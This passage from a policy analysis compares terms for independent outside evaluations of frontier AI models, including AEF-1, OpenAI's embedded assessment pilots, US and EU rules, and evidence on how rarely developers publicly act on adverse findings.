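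Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, a developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's checklist is too narrow. One question covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, which leaves out people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the answer to that question was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about conflicts of interest from the past few years, and *PNAS* asks about the past 48 months.

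A stricter checklist wouldn't stop a developer from publishing two of five test reports and keeping the other three private. Evaluators fill in the checklist for one evaluation at a time, so the two published reports could still comply fully.

The September 2026 letter from the AI Evaluator Forum addresses more of the problem. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their evidence, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons such as security and privacy. They also ask for funding that continues when findings are unflattering, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They want evaluators to be free to share where they disagree with each other or with the company's own employees. This would be especially useful to a deployer, who could learn why A and C disagree without reconstructing the reasons from two separate reports. But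 the letter leaves the choice of evaluators to the companies.

OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will state publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

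Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline set by the White House. The agreement carries out part of the voluntary White House Accord of September. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under that accord. Because the companies hire the auditors, they control the selection. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditor deadline.

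Congress has not passed any of the main federal proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three of them would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the developer would not choose those evaluators. A deployer would benefit directly only if the government published their findings or used them to block unsafe models.

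California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any. Compulsory audits can achieve little if the law is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools, which seems to have had little effect on employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) covered 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers had so much discretion over whether the law applied to them that the researchers couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken it.

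In the EU, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to send the regulator any available outside reports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission demand model weights and every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

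| Terms | Payment | Selection | Publication | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No financial control by the developer | Checks for conflicts of interest | Evaluator documents its working conditions | Covers one evaluation at a time |
| September letter | No reward that depends on findings | Company chooses among independent groups | Evaluator decides, with limited redactions | Evaluators can share how conclusions differ |
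| Transluce's pilot | No fee | OpenAI approves staff | Nothing on internal-only models | Appeals over access and redactions |
| White House deadline | Left to the companies | Companies hire | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government evaluators | Depends on the government | Not its main concern |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Summaries and extent of outside involvement | Not covered |
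| EU Code | Evaluators must be independent | Developer appoints | Available reports go to the regulator | Not covered |

None of these terms clearly requires a developer to give deployers a list of every outside test it commissioned. A deployer can ask for such a list in its contract, along with a signed statement that the list is complete.

### Why stricter terms are difficult

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Developers have secrets to protect, and the two companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets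 but leave fewer evaluators for each developer and make models harder to compare.

Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. The UK AI Security Institute describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be open about their aims and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. That seems right, but an evaluator can withhold those details and still publish its verdict, its threshold and the number of tests. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security hole, provided the eventual report includes the results from both before and after the fix.

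Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Trask and colleagues tested a technical solution on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory. Each side can check which software is running there before it sends anything. The evaluator then receives summary results without seeing the model's weights, and the developer never sees the questions. Unless someone finds a flaw in the protection, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. In this pilot, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, two roles that an evaluator might prefer to keep separate. The method also doesn't settle whether the evaluator may publish the results.

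Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to people who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids these risks. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones then discount everyone's claims. The same argument supports requiring all developers to disclose, since none would be disadvantaged by being the only one to do so.

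Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first part. Evaluators would then depend less on any one developer, but the Forum's members are developers, so someone else would need to manage the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Either body could pay evaluators centrally, as in Gujarat, but to copy the rest of that system it would also have to assign them at random and check their work.

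Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and for some risks there may be only two or three. But it can still help if they differ in strictness. Suppose half of them pass 10% of unsafe models and the other half pass 50%, while all pass 90% of safe ones. A safe model is then 3 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a randomly assigned evaluator, but only 1.8 times as likely if the developer always picks a lenient one.

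The most immediate objection is that an evaluator may lose its access if it insists on strict terms. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot because nobody was forcing the company to do it, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that some can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

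A deployer is probably better off with a restricted report than with none, as long as the evaluator can describe the restrictions. But an evaluator that wants future access to the developer's models has a reason to soften its findings, even if it takes no money. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address. Laws that guarantee access would weaken this pressure, because a developer couldn't end the arrangement in response to an unfavorable report.

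### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Even a published finding may not lead to a fix. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. It classed 179 of these as significant risks, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

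Companies may have addressed some of the 86% of problems counted as having no response, because a response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A developer that fixed a fault without announcing it, or left the evaluator to announce the repair, would count as not responding. Still, a deployer that can't find a documented response has no good reason to assume that the developer fixed the problem. It should ask which version contains the repair and who retested it.

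Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented use in government policy, and only one case involved binding action. The sample includes only published reports, so it can't show how developers responded to findings they persuaded evaluators to keep private.
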